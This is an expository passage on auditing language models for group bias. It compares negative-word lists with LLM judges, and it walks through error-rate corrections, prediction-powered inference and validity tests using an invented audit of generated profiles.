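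Language model judges give highly repeatable scores as long as the model stays the same. When Rathje and colleagues ran GPT-4 Turbo twice, a day apart, kappa was between 0.93 and 0.99. Changing the model is riskier, and a newer one isn't always better. On English tweets, the F1 score for sentiment fell from 0.69 with GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0.62 with GPT-4 Turbo. In the baseball study, replacing GPT-4.1 with GPT-5.2 lowered the average predicted rating by 0.26 points, although the prompt and surveys were the same. An auditor who scored one group's texts before such a change and another's afterwards would find a gap caused entirely by the change of judge. Keeping a copy of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, avoids this. Word lists change between versions too, but an auditor can easily keep an old version.

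The best argument for counting words is that other people can find the mistakes. Kashif and colleagues could trace a strange result to the word "can" in HurtLex, delete it and measure the effect. Nobody can remove a single mistaken association from GPT-5.5 that way. But Nakamura and colleagues note that keyword rules, though trivial to replicate, usually sacrifice validity, so this argument supports using a count to check a judge, not to replace one.

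Hong and colleagues used word lists this way, sorting the fans' comments by whether they contained positive or negative words. In the best run, GPT-4.1's predictions were within one point of the fan's rating for 86% of the comments with only positive words, but just 44% of those with only negative words. The lists were too crude to predict ratings well, but they showed where the judge was least reliable. An auditor can do the same for each group's texts, then read the ones where the judge's score and the word count differ most.

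## How can an auditor test a word list before relying on it?

An auditor can test a word list by having people rate a random sample of the same texts, then checking how often the list misclassifies texts about each group. Suppose a company wants to know whether its model writes more negatively about group A than about group B. The model has written 10,000 short profiles of fictional people from each group. A list of negative words flags 14% of the profiles of group A and 17% of those of group B, so the model seems to write more negatively about group B. The earlier example of a reversed gap used the same percentages, but this auditor doesn't yet know the list's error rates.

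### Saying what "negative" means

Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025), in *Toward Valid Measurement of (Un)fairness for Generative AI*, recommend defining the construct before choosing a metric. They start with a sentence that names the amount, concept, outputs and population. Here that sentence could be "the share of profiles this model writes from these prompts that make the person look bad".

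They then ask what the harm is, which factors should not affect it, and which could justify a difference. In this audit, the harm is an unflattering portrayal, and group membership should not affect it. But a negative profile may be justified if the prompt says that someone was convicted of fraud, so the auditor should compare profiles written from prompts with the same facts.

Raters also use the definition to decide what to look for. A profile of a cancer patient may contain many negative words without making the patient look bad.

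### Rating a sample

The auditor draws 500 profiles at random from each group. At least two people judge each one without seeing whether the list flagged it, and the auditor settles disagreements by a rule chosen in advance. The auditor then compares the judgements with the flags.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Profiles that raters call negative | 60 | 50 |
| Of these, flagged by the list | 48 | 40 |
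| Profiles that raters call not negative | 440 | 450 |
| Of these, flagged by the list | 22 | 45 |
| Sensitivity | 48 / 60 = 80% | 40 / 50 = 80% |
| False-positive rate | 22 / 440 = 5% | 45 / 450 = 10% |

An auditor who edits the list after reading these profiles needs newly rated profiles to test it. The old error rates no longer apply, and estimating new ones from the same profiles would make the list look too good. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem with house prices, where using the same data to train a model and to correct its predictions made the confidence intervals too narrow.

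### Correcting the flagged rates

The earlier equation for flagged texts can be solved for *p*, the share of texts that really are negative:

p = (q − f) / (s − f)

Here *q* is the share that the list flags, *s* its sensitivity and *f* its false-positive rate. The two groups come out as

p for A = (0.14 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.12

p for B = (0.17 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.10

The model therefore writes negative profiles of group A two percentage points more often. The formula works only if *s* is larger than *f*. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states this condition for the same correction applied to language model judges.

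In this audit, estimating one pair of error rates for both groups would save effort but make the result worse. The pooled false-positive rate is 67 / 890, or 7.5%, and the corrected shares become 8.9% for group A and 13.1% for group B. The gap is still in the wrong direction, and it has grown from 3 points to 4.

Fiedler found the same failure in real data when Mistral Large graded biology answers from two other models. One model was ahead by 4.8 points, but the raw grades put it 12.7 points behind, and a correction that used the same error rates for both models put it 33 points behind. Using separate error rates for each model removed most of this bias, but the interval ran from −64 to +53 points because Mistral Large graded the better model's right and wrong answers almost alike.

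Fiedler suggests checking *s* − *f* for each group before trusting a correction. If it is small, the correction is unstable, and if it differs between groups, each group needs its own error rates. But Fiedler acknowledges that this check can miss a problem. In the invented audit, *s* − *f* is 0.75 for group A and 0.70 for group B. With 500 ratings per group, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −0.10 to 0.20, which includes zero, so the difference looks harmless. Yet the false-positive rates differ by 5 points, with an interval from about 1.6 to 8.4. An auditor should therefore also compare the false-positive rates directly.

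### How many profiles do people need to rate?

If the auditor knew the error rates exactly, the 95% interval for the two-point gap would run from 0.6 to 3.4 points. But the auditor has only estimated them, and the sensitivity for group B rests on just 50 profiles. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula that includes this uncertainty:

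variance of p = [q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)² × f(1 − f)/m₀ + p² × s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s − f)²

In this formula, *n* is the number of profiles the list has scored, and *m₀* and *m₁* are the numbers of profiles that raters labeled not negative and negative. Scoring more profiles shrinks only the first term, which is already the smallest. With this formula, the interval widens to about −3 to 7 points, so the auditor can't tell which group the model treats worse.

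In this case, the auditor would do better to ignore the word list and compare the groups using only the 500 ratings for each. By these ratings, 12% and 10% of the sampled profiles are negative, and the interval for the difference runs from −1.9 to 5.9 percentage points. This interval is narrower than the corrected one because the correction uses the ratings only to estimate the list's errors, not to compare the groups directly.

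Lee and colleagues calculated when the correction beats ratings alone, assuming the scored set is very large. A scorer that is equally accurate on positive and negative cases must be right at least 85% of the time even when half of the texts are positive, and about 93% of the time when only 10% are. None of the seven language model judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of users' votes between pairs of answers, was accurate enough. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier test. Few of the word lists in earlier sections come close to this standard.

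### Combining ratings with counts

Prediction-powered inference, introduced by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, starts from the ratings and uses the cheap scores to adjust them:

estimate = share rated negative + λ × (share flagged in all texts − share flagged in the rated sample)

Suppose that, by chance, the list flags 16% of group A's rated profiles but 14% of all group A profiles. The rated sample then probably contains too many negative profiles. If raters called 13% of the sample negative and λ is 0.6, the estimate is 13% + 0.6 × (14% − 16%) = 11.8%.

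The original method sets λ to 1. *PPI++* (2023) chooses λ from the data, so that a poor word list gets little weight, and reports that this is essentially never worse than using ratings alone. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate remains unbiased for any fixed λ, even when the automated score is biased. The method also works with average scores, so an auditor could combine VADER scores with ratings on a seven-point scale.

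The table compares three approaches to the invented audit. Its last column gives the number of ratings needed for an 80% chance of detecting the two-point gap, based on the variance formulas in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* and assuming the list has scored a very large number of profiles.

| Method | 95% interval with 500 ratings per group | Ratings needed per group |
|---|---|---|
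| Correction with separate error rates | −3 to 7 | about 6,000 |
| Ratings alone | −1.9 to 5.9 | about 3,800 |
| PPI++ | −1.0 to 5.0 | about 2,300 |

Two points is a small gap. If the true shares were 15% and 10%, ratings alone would need only about 700 profiles per group.

The correction has an advantage over prediction-powered inference when the rated sample is older than the texts being audited. Suppose the auditor rated profiles of group B in March, when 10% were negative, and the share rises to 20% by June while the list's error rates stay the same. The list then flags 24%. The correction gives the correct share, (0.24 − 0.10) / 0.70 = 20%, but prediction-powered inference with λ = 1 gives 10% + (24% − 17%) = 17%. Lee and colleagues prefer the correction for this reason. It still depends on stable error rates, which could change if the topic or style of the texts changes.

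*Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) presents design-based supervised learning, which lets the auditor choose some texts for rating more often than others, as long as every text has a known, nonzero chance of being chosen. Suppose the auditor rates one in four flagged profiles and one in 40 of the rest. For group A, this gives 246 negative profiles, 240 of them flagged, so sensitivity would appear to be 98%, and the false-positive rate would appear to be 34%. Counting each flagged profile four times and each of the others 40 times restores the true values of 80% and 5%.

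The method first trains a model on the rated texts to predict the rating of every text from its cheap score and other features, such as topic. An unrated text keeps its prediction, while a rated one gets

adjusted label = prediction + (rating − prediction) / chance of being chosen

For example, if raters read one in four flagged profiles, and they call one with a prediction of 0.7 not negative (0), its adjusted label is 0.7 − 0.7 / 0.25 = −2.1. That value is meaningless for a single profile, but the average is right because each flagged profile that raters read also represents three that nobody read. The auditor can then use the adjusted labels in a regression that compares the groups while holding topic and length fixed.

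Egami and colleagues tested the method on 18 datasets, using language models as the automated scorers. On a toxicity task, the model was right only 57% of the time, and using its labels directly gave an estimated share that was off by 35 percentage points. With 100 expert labels, the method removed this bias, but its typical error was 4.9 points, compared with 5.0 for the expert labels alone. On a misinformation task, where the model was right 78% of the time, the method reduced the typical error from 5.0 to 4.3, about as much as adding 35 expert labels would. A word list that is often wrong would therefore probably save an auditor very little expert labeling.

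*Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on four datasets. Design-based supervised learning was more accurate on average, but on one dataset it did worse than expert labels alone, and the researchers couldn't explain why. Both methods became unstable with fewer than 200 expert labels. The researchers were estimating several regression coefficients at once, which takes more data than estimating a single share.

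### Cheaper checks

Checks that need few or no ratings can reveal that a gap is fragile, but they can't show that the list measures the right thing.

The most useful test is to list the words that produce the gap. Suppose the auditor sorts the flagged profiles by the words that triggered the flag, and the profiles in the first two rows contain no other listed words.

| Flagged because of | Group A, per 1,000 profiles | Group B, per 1,000 profiles |
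|---|---|---|
| "pain" | 12 | 38 |
| "cancer" | 5 | 24 |
| Any other word | 123 | 108 |
| Total | 140 | 170 |

Without "pain" and "cancer", the list flags 12.3% of group A's profiles and 10.8% of group B's, so the gap reverses. Reading 20 profiles with each word would show whether the profiles make anyone look bad or just mention an illness. The auditor shouldn't delete words only because they favour one group, since that could produce any conclusion. Judging each word from examples with the group hidden, then recalculating the gap on new profiles, is safer.

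For a quicker check, the auditor can drop each of the 20 or so most frequent words in turn and recompute the gap. If removing one word changes the gap's sign, the finding depends mostly on that word. The auditor can also recompute the gap on random halves of the list and see how often its sign stays the same.

Trying a second lexicon is another check, but the auditor should first remove the words that both lists share, such as "pain" and "cancer".

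Differences in profile length can also create a gap between groups, as they can with HONEST scores. If each word in a harmless profile has a 0.1% chance of being a false match, the list will flag 5% of 50-word profiles and 10% of 105-word ones. That difference in length alone could produce the false-positive rates in this audit. Comparing profiles of similar length removes this effect, and comparing profiles on the same topic removes the effect of subject matter. If the model writes longer profiles of one group, the auditor should report that as a separate finding.

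Finally, the auditor can run comparisons where no gap should appear. If the auditor splits the 10,000 profiles of group A into random halves, the gap between the halves should be less than about 1.4 points in 95 of 100 splits. This checks only for noise, because both halves cover the same topics. A harder test is to request one set of profiles with group A's usual mix of topics and another with group B's, without mentioning either group. If a three-point gap still appears, the original gap probably reflects topics rather than how the model treats the groups.

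### Eight tests of a bias measure

Bias researchers rarely test their measures this thoroughly. Rishi Bommasani and Percy Liang tried to set a standard in *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement*, which defines bias as the distance between how strongly a concept, such as a profession, is associated with each group and how strongly it should be. Their text measure counts three-sentence passages that mention a profession and words for only one group. They also built measures for embeddings, and HELM adopted their measures as its defaults.

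| Criterion | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Do results for well-known cases look sensible? | Professions matched American stereotypes, except librarians in Wikipedia |
| Content validity | Does the formula match the definition of bias? | Argued from the definition, without data |
| Convergent validity | Do automatic counts agree with human judgements? | Rank correlation of .90 across eight professions |
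| Predictive validity | Does bias in embeddings track American employment? | .83 for gender and .84 for race across decades, .42 and .37 across professions |
| Hypothesis validity | Can the measure help answer research questions? | Seven of eight "debiasing" attempts did not reduce bias |
| Consequential validity | Does using the measure do good? | HELM used it for more than 30 models, with effects still unknown |
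| Agreement between annotators | Do five people label 40 passages alike? | Kappa of 0.79 |
| Sensitivity to choices | Do results survive shorter word lists? | Rank correlations of at least .85 with the full lists |

The convergent result is the most relevant to word counts. The annotators and the counts agreed at .73 when both used single sentences, and agreement rose with more context. But the test covered only eight professions. Several, such as carpenter and nurse, have strong gender stereotypes, and "businessman" and "businesswoman" state the gender in the word itself.

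The predictive results apply only to the embedding measure. The correlations across decades use about ten data points, and two quantities that both change steadily over a century will correlate even if they are unrelated. Across individual professions, three older embedding measures did better on gender, with correlations of .51 to .63.

Bommasani and Liang point out that nobody has a ground truth for bias, so they collect several kinds of evidence. No single measure passed all eight of their tests. The tests omit discriminant validity, so a measure that mostly tracked topic could do well. Their protocol is a good starting point, but an auditor checking a list of negative words should add a test of whether its counts mostly track topic.

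### Results that people can act on

A valid measure can still be useless to the person who receives the result. In *Metrics for What, Metrics for Whom*, Delobelle, Attanasio and colleagues (2024) call a bias measure actionable if its results enable informed decisions. They want designers to state why the measure is needed, what bias it measures, what values it can take and which is ideal, where it should be used, and how reliable it is.

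One review covered 146 papers that proposed bias measures. The bias being measured was unclear in 25% of them, and 47% named no intended use. Most papers (77%) stated an ideal result, but only about a third of those discussed it. The review gives the number of papers that discussed reliability as 28 in one place and 59 in another, but both are a minority.

Amazon's CV-screening system is an example of people acting on results. The company learned that the system ranked women lower, partly because of words such as "women's". It edited the system to treat those terms neutrally, and later stopped using it to rank candidates. A word count can provide this kind of detail by showing which words to investigate.

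In *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms*, Harvey, Sheng and colleagues (2025) asked 12 people who evaluate language model systems about published tools for measuring harms such as stereotyping. All 12 had rejected at least one tool, and no more than two had used the same tool. One participant had examined a dataset meant to measure gender bias in hate speech detection and found that many of its examples merely contained gender keywords. Another needed tests for workplace situations rather than general chat.

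Some problems were unrelated to validity. Security rules prevented some evaluators from sending customers' data to outside tools, and others had no time to search for existing tools. Interviewees seldom considered reliability, perhaps because they had already rejected tools for other reasons. Harvey and colleagues got only one interview from emailing 73 strangers, and people who had struggled with these tools may have been more willing to talk. The study is good evidence that these problems exist, but not of how common they are.

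One interviewee complained that after running a tool, "you end up with a number" and can't tell when it becomes a problem. Harvey and colleagues recommend publishing typical scores for known datasets and explaining what different scores mean. In the invented audit, the company could act more easily on "20 more negative profiles per 1,000 for group A", with the interval and some examples, than on a raw lexicon score. Harvey and colleagues also want tools that users can modify, but say users must check validity again in each new setting. For a word list, that means rating a new sample from each group.
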